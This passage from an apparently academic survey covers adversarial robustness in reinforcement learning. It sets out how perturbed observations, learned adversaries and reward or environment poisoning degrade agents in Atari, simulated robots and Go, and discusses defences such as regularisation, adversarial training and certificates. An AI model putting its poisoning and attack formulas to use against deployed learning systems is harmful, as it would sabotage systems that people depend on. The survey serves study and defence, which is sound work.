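and alters the screen only when the gap exceeds a threshold. It then makes the victim choose the action it liked least. Across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the steps lowered the score as much, on average, as attacking all of them. Lin's team expected fewer altered frames to be harder to notice, but did not test the attack against a detector.

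An attacker can also steer the victim to a chosen state. Lin's team trained a model to predict future screens from a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target screen, and samples new sequences similar to those. It then alters the current screen so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again at the next step. With targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, where enemies appeared at random and made future screens hard to predict. The targets were states that random play could reach, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could bring about any harmful outcome it chose.

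### Acting on a false state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may substitute for the true state $s$. Usually $B(s)$ contains every observation that differs from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each input. The adversary picks a false observation $h(s)$ from this set, and then

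$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h(s)), \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

The agent chooses its action based on the false observation, but the result depends on the environment's true state. If a self-driving car's navigation system reports the wrong position, the car may steer into a wall that should be further ahead according to that position.

For a fixed policy, the value under the worst possible adversary satisfies

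$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Without the minimum, and with $\hat s = s$, this is the standard equation for a policy's value.

Zhang's team illustrates the model with three states and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always chooses correctly has a value of 100. If the adversary can pass off any state as any other, it can make this agent choose wrongly every time, and the value falls to 0. An agent that ignores its observations and chooses at random has a value of 50 with or without the attack. An agent that always takes the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states but 0 from the third. In this example, no policy is best from every state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process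 with finitely many states and actions always has such a policy.

The equation also shows why finding the best attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false observation $\hat s$, its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state follows

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, just as it is when an attacker trains an opponent. A gradient attack such as Huang's is based only on the current step, whereas a learned attacker can accept less immediate damage to lead the victim into a worse situation later.

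In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed that neural network errors only partly explain why agents are vulnerable to altered observations. In their example, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a target, using a policy stored exactly in a table. An adversary that could shift the agent's reported position by one cell repeatedly sent the agent into a trap.

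### Learned attackers and gradient attacks compared

The 2021 attack uses PPO to train a network that outputs a change to each observation, clipped to the allowed size. The attacker only has to run the victim and doesn't need access to its weights. The attack is practical for simulated robots, whose observations contain 11 to 111 numbers in these tests, but much harder for Atari, where the attacker would have to choose thousands of pixel values at every step.

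In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) split the attack into two parts. A learned director chooses which action to push the victim towards, and a gradient calculation finds the change to the observation that does this best. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has far less to learn, but the gradient calculation requires the victim's weights.

The table gives average rewards for undefended robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. All attacks on a given robot used the same limit $\epsilon$. The two gradient attacks come from the 2020 paper. One changes the victim's action as much as possible, and the other follows a separately trained estimate of how good each action is.

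| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Gradient: largest change in action | Gradient: estimated value | Learned attacker | Director and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

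The strongest gradient attack mostly made the robots stop or fall. The learned attackers also made some robots move backwards, which is why those robots' rewards are negative.

On Atari, planning ahead helped only when the attacker's learning problem was manageable. With a limit of 0.0002 per pixel, Huang's gradient attack lowered a Pong agent's score from 21 to −10. The 2021 attacker hardly learned anything useful and left the score at 20, while the director lowered it to −21, the minimum. In Road Runner, the agent's score fell from 46,278 to 17,012 under Huang's attack, 43,615 under the 2021 attacker and 0 under the director.

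### Training agents to withstand false observations

Attacking an agent during training, the obvious defence, often prevents it from learning at all. Zhang's team tried this in 2020 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. An agent trained normally earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest attack. An agent attacked during half of its training steps earned only 174 even without an attack afterwards, and one attacked during every step earned 6.

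Their own defence, smoothness regularisation, adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\bigr).$$

$D$ measures how much the agent's choice of action changes when the adversary replaces $s$ with $\hat s$. Finding the maximum of $D$ is hard, so one version of the method calculates an upper bound by tracking the range of possible values through each layer of the network.

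The penalty has a theoretical justification. Zhang's team proved that the loss of value under the best attack is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \cdot \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\bigr),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. The bound is very loose, however. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front is about 19,800, although no attack could cost more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack can change probabilities by no more than about 1%.

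The penalty worked much better in practice than this suggests. On Atari, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, an undefended Pong agent's score fell from 21 to −21 under attack, while the regularised agent's stayed at 21. In Bank Heist, the undefended agent's score fell from 1,308 to 56, while the regularised agent scored 1,235 normally and 1,232 under attack.

In 2021, Zhang's team instead alternated between training the agent and training an attacker, each against the other's latest version. They also gave the agent a memory of earlier observations and actions, which can reveal more about the true state when a single false observation is impossible to recognise. In the grid example, a controller with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the effect of a fixed adversary.

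Memory could also help an agent detect an attack. If an agent steps right and its reported position moves left, something is wrong, even if the error is small. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep the whole sequence of false observations consistent with the agent's actions, and limiting the size of each change doesn't guarantee this.

Sun's team replaced the attacker in alternating training with their own director-based attacker. They then tested all the defences against the five attacks in the table above. Each cell gives the normal reward, followed by the lowest average reward under any of the attacks.

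| Robot | Undefended | Smoothness penalty | Alternating training, with memory and penalty | Alternating training with the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 |
| Walker | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

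Every defence raised the worst result, but earlier tests had made the older defences look much safer than they were. The regularised Ant kept a reward of 3,412 against the strongest attack from 2020. The learned attacker cut this to 2,511, and the director made the robot run backwards. The director may not be the strongest possible attack either. The Hopper trained against the director got its worst result against the older learned attacker, so training against one strong attack had left it more vulnerable to another.

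The effect of regularisation on normal performance varied by task. It halved the normal reward on HalfCheetah, and a very strong penalty left only 1,436 on Hopper. But on Humanoid, a robot that is hard to train, the penalty raised the normal reward from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang's team concluded that a robust objective can help even when there is no attacker.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

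Training an attacker alongside the agent roughly doubles the amount of experience required. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this by training a network to estimate the agent's worst-case value directly:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Bigr].$$

$A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could cause in state $s'$ by altering the observation within the limit. The method approximates this set by bounding the network's outputs. The approximation may include actions that no attack could cause, which makes the estimate of worst-case value pessimistic. The agent then learns to choose actions with both a high normal value and a high worst-case value.

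This can change which route an agent takes, whereas a smoothness penalty mainly makes it follow the same route more steadily. In the paper's example, one of two paths home passes close to a bomb. Even a slight error there could be fatal, so the agent should take the other path. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the method achieved 20% more reward under the strongest attack than alternating training with the director, and it used about half the training experience and time. The robot learned to lower its body, while the earlier method produced one that hopped on a single leg. Liang's team suspected that the hopping was a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

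*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also tries to avoid the cost of a separate attacker, with a "virtual" form of alternating training.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of harm. The simplest kind proves that no allowed attack can change the agent's choice of a single action. This is true if the preferred action's lowest possible score, over all observations in $B(s)$, is above the highest possible score of every other action. Zhang's team certified all the actions their regularised agents took in test games of Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner.

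If every action in a run has a certificate, the attack can't change the score. But one uncertified action can break the guarantee, because it may take the agent to states nobody checked. A perfect certificate also doesn't mean the agent plays well. The certified Freeway agent scored 30, compared with 34 for an agent trained the ordinary way, and an agent that ignored the screen would be even easier to certify.

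Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead certify the total reward, and allow individual actions to change. Their method, a form of randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the agent acts on it. The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole run,

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le B,$$

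and can spend it whenever it likes, taking into account everything that has happened so far. The noise makes attacked and normal runs statistically similar, which limits how much their results can differ. If the agent reaches a certain reward with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under any allowed attack it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\bigr),$$

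where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof shows that the worst case is an attacker that spends its entire budget on one input at the first step.

Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games with the noise. If the attacker's budget is half the standard deviation of the noise, the agent is guaranteed to win at least 78%. If the budget is twice the standard deviation, the guarantee falls to 24%. Developers have to estimate the win rate with noise from test runs, so the guarantee also depends on how reliable that estimate is.

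Even tiny changes use up the budget quickly when they cover many pixels and screens. Changing all 7,056 pixels of one screen by 0.001 uses 0.084, and doing so for 1,000 screens uses about 2.7. Guaranteeing the 78% against such an attack would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5. Because screen brightness runs only from 0 to 1, that much noise would leave the agent practically blind. The method is more useful against short or concentrated attacks. In Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents earned under a practical attack.

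*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves tighter bounds than Kumar's team did for larger budgets, especially in Freeway, but finds that too much noise lowers the reward. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both single actions and total reward. Most of this work concerns average or total reward, but *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends certification to agents that also consider risk.

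These certificates cover only the stated kind and size of change. Rotating a camera slightly can change many pixels by far more than the limit, though a person would hardly notice. An agent can also be vulnerable to changes that its training didn't cover. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Korkmaz found in 2023 that even leading robustly trained Atari agents fail under changes in directions that don't depend on the particular policy. An attacker can find such changes without the agent's weights, and ordinary changes in lighting or camera position might have a similar effect. Attacks are also moving beyond simple pixel noise, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to guide its false observations.

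### Extra stones on a Go board

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked for changes to a Go position that hardly affect the game, since a position has no pixels to adjust slightly. The researchers added one or two stones in settled territory, where a move is worth no more than a pass. They accepted a change only if KataGo, using 800 simulations per move (close to what other papers call visits), rated the original and altered positions within 10 percentage points of each other.

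An attack on the program's choice of move succeeded if the program played well in the original position but, in the altered one, chose a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 points. The original move also had to remain good in the altered position. A game contains about 600,000 altered positions to check. The team searched backwards from the end of each game and used quick tests to rule out most candidates, which made the search over 100 times faster than checking them all.

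In 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the attack found at least one such position in every game when KataGo played without search or with 25 simulations. With 50 simulations, it succeeded in 68% of the games using up to two stones, and in 21% using only one. In one position, KataGo could have captured a large white group, but adding two irrelevant stones made it save four of its own stones instead. These are percentages of games, and the attacker could pick the most favourable moment in each, so they don't measure how often KataGo misplays altered positions.

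The team asked three amateur players to check 100 examples. They quickly recognised 90% of the added stones as meaningless, and agreed about the rest after discussion. They identified all the mistakes that programs made without search, but only 70% of those made with it. The other mistakes were too subtle for them to confirm.

Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could dictate KataGo's moves. They also point out that its network receives the recent moves as an input, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo has just chosen a poor move. When Lan's team averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the attack's success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two. So the move history explains some of the mistakes, but probably not most of them.

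The amount of search also limits how far the result applies to superhuman play. Lan's team considered 50 simulations enough for superhuman strength in leading programs, but Wang's team estimated that KataGo needs about 128 visits. The attack was already becoming less effective at 50 simulations.

Lan's team presented the altered positions mainly as a test of how well a program generalises, because a person can play sensibly from any legal position. They acknowledged that they had no systematic way to lead a program into these positions. The cyclic attack later provided one, but for positions with large rings instead of irrelevant stones.

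## Training for disturbed actions and changed dynamics

An agent can fail even when its observations are accurate if its surroundings respond differently than they did in training. A robot may carry a heavier load, cross a slippery floor or have a motor that executes commands badly. Developers can prepare for such changes by training the agent for the worst case within stated limits.

### Robust Markov decision processes

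A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities $P$ with a collection $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark, trace this model to two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. It becomes practical to solve if the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that the worst case for one action in one state doesn't restrict the worst case anywhere else. The value of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

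$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the allowed probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. An algorithm can start with a guess for $V$ and apply the equation to every state until the values settle. Each application is called a backup.

Suppose a robot can take a fast route or a careful one. Each route can lead to a good state worth 100 or a bad state worth 0, with no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9.

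| Route | Expected chance of the good state | Value | Largest allowed fall in that chance | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 81 | 0.20 | 63 |
| Careful | 0.80 | 72 | 0.05 | 67.5 |

An ordinary backup chooses the fast route and gives the state a value of 81. The robust backup chooses the careful route and gives the state a value of 67.5. The choice changes once the fast route's chance of success may fall by more than 0.15. If the original estimates were right, choosing the careful route lowers the value by 9. The robust backup chooses differently here only because the fast route's chance of success is more uncertain. If both chances could fall by the same amount, the fast route would still be the better choice.

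Rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, while another action does the reverse. If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 but is the same for both actions, an agent that flips a coin between them reaches the good state half the time. But if $p$ can differ between the actions, then in the worst case both always lead to the bad state, and no policy can guarantee any chance of reaching the good one.

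Links within a single state, as in this example, still allow an efficient solution, although the agent may have to randomise. Links between states make the problem harder. For example, a floor's friction affects every step a robot takes, but a rectangular set allows the floor to be icy wherever the robot needs grip and sticky wherever it needs to slide. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, prove that the problem without rectangularity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies intermediate models that allow some links between states.

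### An adversary that pushes the robot

These exact methods need a table of states and an explicit uncertainty set. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) avoid both in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by treating simulator errors as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. They therefore train a second agent to push the robot at chosen points on its body with limited force.

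The adversary earns the negative of the robot's reward. Training first improves the robot for several iterations against a frozen adversary, then improves the adversary against the frozen robot, and repeats. Pinto's team compared this with ordinary training on five simulated tasks, using 50 training runs per task. The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs it.

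| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Adversarial training improved the best policies on only two tasks, but it raised the average over all 50 runs on every task except the pendulum, where the methods did about equally well. The more important test changed the robots' mass and friction, which had stayed constant during training. Adversarially trained policies kept significantly more of their reward as the torso or pendulum became lighter or heavier. They also did better when friction changed, which caused a sharp drop in ordinary policies' performance. When mass and friction varied together on Hopper and HalfCheetah,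 adversarial training did better for most combinations.

The adversary's behaviour helps explain why training against pushes also helped with changes in friction. While Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary's pushes counteracted gravity and reduced friction. With the pendulum, the adversary sometimes pushed in the direction the cart was already moving. The cart then had to speed up to keep the pole balanced, and risked running out of room.

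### Replacing or blending the agent's action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's own actions. In their probabilistic model, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$, which resembles a sudden shove. In their noisy model, the robot always carries out a blend,

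$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a,$$

which resembles a constant force such as extra weight. A developer only has to choose $\alpha$, and this choice defines the uncertainty set.

The probabilistic model is a special case of a rectangular robust Markov decision process. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of carrying out action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing under the same threat, its Bellman equation is

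$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1. Beside a cliff, the best action is worth 100 and the worst is worth 0, so the position is worth 90. Further from the edge, the best action is worth 95 and the worst is worth 85, so the position is worth 94. The agent therefore stays further from the edge. The agent's choice and the adversary's choice don't affect each other in this equation, so neither needs to randomise. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives a learning algorithm for this model that needs close to the least experience possible.

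In the noisy model, randomising can help. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, actions range from −1 to 1, and the reward is the absolute value of the blended action. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the reward is 0. If the agent flips a coin between 1 and −1, it earns 0.5 on average, whatever the adversary does.

Tessler's team trained neural networks with both models and tested them on simulated robots whose masses differed from those in training. In most tasks, both models did better than ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot, so the benefit must come partly from something other than preparation for an adversary. With the noisy model, most of the improvement remained when the adversary affected only the learning calculation and never the robot's movements. Tessler's team suggest that training for disturbed actions acts as regularisation, which discourages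 a network from depending on fine details of its training. Small changes in training settings could radically change the noisy model's results.

### Why one adversary may not be enough

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the adversary settles on one direction in each place, the robot learns to lean against that wind and may topple when the wind stops or reverses. Adding random noise to the wind doesn't solve this, because the robot can learn that the gusts cancel out on average.

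Vinitsky's team therefore trained many adversaries, as Czempin and Gleave later did in competitive games, and picked one at random for each run. If the robot leans too far against wind from one side, another adversary can exploit this by blowing from the other, so the robot eventually has to walk in a way that withstands both.

Vinitsky's team tested the method on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, using the noisy model of disturbed actions. Training against a single adversary didn't consistently help, and new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policies. Training against a population improved robustness on all three robots. The team chose training settings by testing policies under separate changes in mass and friction, because a high reward during training might only mean that the adversary was weak.

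### Robustness without a trained adversary

Domain randomisation replaces the adversary with chance. A designer lists the physical quantities that might differ in the real world, such as mass and friction, and gives each a range. The simulator draws new values $\xi$ for every run, and the agent learns to do well on average:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[J(\pi, \xi)\bigr].$$

Researchers have used domain randomization to move policies for pushing a puck and flying a quadcopter from simulation to real hardware. Its weakness is that it maximizes average performance, so a policy can sacrifice some combinations of mass and friction to do better on others. Vinitsky's team found that it could produce brittle policies even within the ranges used in training, while their population method gave comparable robustness without this problem. EPOpt is a compromise that draws random values but trains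 only on the worst runs.

Maximum-entropy learning gives some robustness without either an adversary or a list of physical quantities. It adds a bonus for unpredictable actions, the entropy $H(\pi)$ of the policy in each state, which can be written as a worst case:

$$H(\pi) = \min_q \Bigl[-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log q(a)\Bigr].$$

Here $q$ can be any probability distribution over the actions. The agent therefore behaves as if an adversary chose $q$ and then added $-\log q(a)$ to its reward for taking action $a$. With two actions, an agent that always takes the same one gets no bonus, because the adversary sets that action's $q$ to 1. An agent that flips a coin is guaranteed an average bonus of at least 0.69. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case reward over a particular set of altered reward functions.

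*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) also proves the converse, that for any set of reward functions, some single reward makes maximum-entropy learning find a robust policy. The proof constructs that reward from the robust policy itself, which limits the result's practical use. Eysenbach and Levine extended the argument to changed dynamics in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They take the logarithm of the original reward and add a bonus for unpredictable next states. The resulting objective gives a lower bound on performance under the worst dynamics in a certain set. The proof determines the form of that set, so it may not match the disturbances a developer worries about.

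### When the adversary is too strong

Alternating training can become unstable even in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current one and losses are quadratic. Suppose a controller tries to keep a number $x$ at zero. At each step it applies $u = -kx$, the adversary adds a push $w$, and the next value is $x + u + w$. The controller's loss is $x^2 + u^2$, and the adversary's reward is that loss minus $3w^2$.

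A constant push $w$ drives $x$ to $w/k$, where the controller exactly cancels it. The controller then pays

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) w^2$$

at every step. Without an adversary, the best controller has a $k$ of about 0.62 and so pays $3.62w^2$. The adversary makes a profit of $0.62w^2$, which grows without limit as it pushes harder. Increasing $k$ to 0.82 reduces the payment to $2.48w^2$, and large pushes no longer pay. So a robust controller exists, but training may never find it if the adversary learns for too long against the original one. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives a general condition for this kind of system, and the adversary may use arbitrarily large disturbances if it fails.

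According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary in Pinto's method can also learn faster than the robot, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. The paper instead bases the adversary's objective on the ratio of cost to disturbance. In the example above, pushing harder would not improve that ratio. Tessler's team saw a related problem. Their probabilistic model should in theory give the same result whether the agent or the adversary gets more updates, but in practice, giving the adversary more made the agent worse.

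Even stable training can produce a poor policy if the limits are too wide. In the two-route example, if the chance of success on each route could fall to zero, both routes would have a worst-case value of 0, giving the robot no reason to prefer one. Pinto's team note that a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. This may be why Tessler's probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum, but the team had tuned its settings on a different robot, which could also explain the result.

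Training against an adversary doesn't guarantee safety, even when disturbances stay within the stated bounds. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) tested several controllers under adversarial disturbances within those bounds. Pinto's method and the ordinary controllers became unstable or suffered much larger losses, while controllers with a mathematical guarantee remained stable. The paper's own guaranteed neural controllers also performed better under normal conditions than older guaranteed methods.

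### Comparing methods across disturbances

Researchers have usually tested each method on the disturbance it was designed for. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which users can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, separately or together. In one experiment, a language model chose false observations for a simulated Ant robot, and these lowered its performance more than random noise from the same range did.

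In a broader comparison in October 2026, Chen's team trained 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms, froze the resulting policies and tested them under 220 disturbances. They scaled each task's scores so that 0 and 100 matched reference results. Robust methods led by 10.3 points on average under the mildest changes, such as making gravity 10% stronger or weaker for the walking robots. Under the largest changes, such as changing gravity by 40%, the lead shrank to 5.1 points, and both groups did much worse.

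No method was best against everything. Among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation combined with maximum-entropy learning did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. Alternating training with memory and a smoothness penalty did best under disturbed observations and disturbed actions, although Zhang's team had designed it only for false observations. That method trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 1 or 2 million for the other simulator-trained methods, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

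Chen's team used a hopping robot and a robot arm that pushes an object to test this method and the strongest method trained on fixed data. Both did much worse when several disturbances occurred together, falling below half their normal score. Delays alone lowered the hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes it fall.

A policy can also earn high reward under changed conditions while behaving unsafely. In a test where a robot arm opened a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 99.6% of runs but exceeded the joint strain limit in all of them. A policy also trained for safety succeeded equally often and stayed within the limit in 84% of runs.

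Most of the benchmark's disturbances are random or fixed in advance. Its adversarial disturbances of actions follow simple rules, such as opposing the action the agent has just chosen. Its adversarial disturbances of observations are stronger, because a gradient attack searches for a small change that alters the policy's action. But Chen's team didn't train a new adversary against each finished policy. Vinitsky's team used such adversaries to exploit agents that had trained against a single adversary. The scores are therefore a good guide to how the methods cope with ordinary changes, but probably overstate how well the policies would withstand an attacker who could study them.

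## Poisoned rewards, environments and demonstrations

Attacks on training change an agent's policy, unlike attacks that alter a finished agent's observations or actions. During training, the agent learns from rewards, the environment's responses and sometimes recorded examples or human judgements, any of which the developer may get from someone else.

### The cheapest change that alters a policy

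Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attack a learner that works from a fixed dataset. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner estimates the environment from these records and calculates the best policy for it. The attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the smallest change to the rewards $\mathbf{r}^0$ that makes the target action better than every other action by a margin $\varepsilon$:

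$$\min_{\mathbf{r}} \lVert \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{r}^0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s, a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the target policy, calculated from the altered rewards.

In their simplest example, an agent in state A or B can stay where it is or move to the other state. Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always staying is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the agent to move every time, with a margin of 1, and the dataset contains each of the four combinations of state and action once. Let $s_A$ and $m_A$ be the altered rewards for staying and moving in A, and $V_A$ the value of being there. The attacker needs

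$$m_A + 0.9 V_B \ge s_A + 0.9 V_A + 1, \qquad m_B + 0.9 V_A \ge s_B + 0.9 V_B + 1.$$

Adding the two conditions cancels the values and leaves $m_A + m_B - s_A - s_B \ge 2$. The left side is −2 under the original rewards, so the sizes of the four changes must add up to at least 4. The smallest attack, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, changes every reward by 1 and has size 2. Staying now appears to earn 0 and moving appears to earn 1. The learner gives moving a value of 10 and staying a value of 9, so it always moves and earns nothing in the real environment.

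Ma and colleagues prove that such an attack always exists for a learner that stores its values in a table. The attacker can write down any table in which the target actions are best, then work backwards to the rewards that produce it. If $V(s')$ is the highest value in the table for the next state $s'$, these rewards are

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr].$$

They also prove lower and upper bounds on the cost, both proportional to how far the target actions originally fall short of the margin. The bounds are loose. In the two-state example they are 0.1 and 3.8, while the true cost is 2.

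The changes can be hard to notice. In a simulation with 400 records, the attack sent a vehicle to a destination the attacker chose. The total change to the rewards was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards by the same measure. But the attacker must have the whole dataset, be able to rewrite any reward in it and know how the learner estimates the environment. Someone who prepares or hosts a dataset could meet the first two conditions.

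### Poisoning an agent as it learns

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, also consider agents that learn by acting, and attackers who change the environment's transitions instead of its rewards. Their attacker needs to know the original environment but not the agent's learning algorithm. They prove that changing rewards can again produce any target policy, while changing transitions sometimes can't. For example, if every state and action earns the same reward, no change in transitions can make one policy better than another. In a simulation with four states, transition attacks became impossible once the required margin exceeded 0.85.

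Against an agent that keeps learning, the attacker can reduce the attack cost by making only the non-target actions look worse. In the two-state example, this means lowering the reward for staying from 1 to −1. The attack cost over the four records would be 2.83 instead of 2, but with a learning agent the attacker changes the reward only when the agent stays. A competent learner chooses inferior actions less and less often, so the average attack cost per step falls towards zero. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extends the attack to rewards and transitions together.

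Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much the attacker can change any one reward. If the limit is $\Delta$, the attack can shift a learned value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run. To reverse a preference, the attacker has to push one value down and another up until they cross. The agent therefore still learns the best policy if

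$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times \text{the smallest gap between the best and second-best action.}$$

An attack always exists if $\Delta$ is greater than $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest gap the attacker has to reverse. In the two-state example, where every gap is 1, the agent is safe if $\Delta$ is below 0.05, and an attack must exist if it is above 0.95. As calculated earlier, changing each reward by slightly more than 0.5 is enough, so the upper threshold is not exact. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a tight characterisation of when an attack is possible in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

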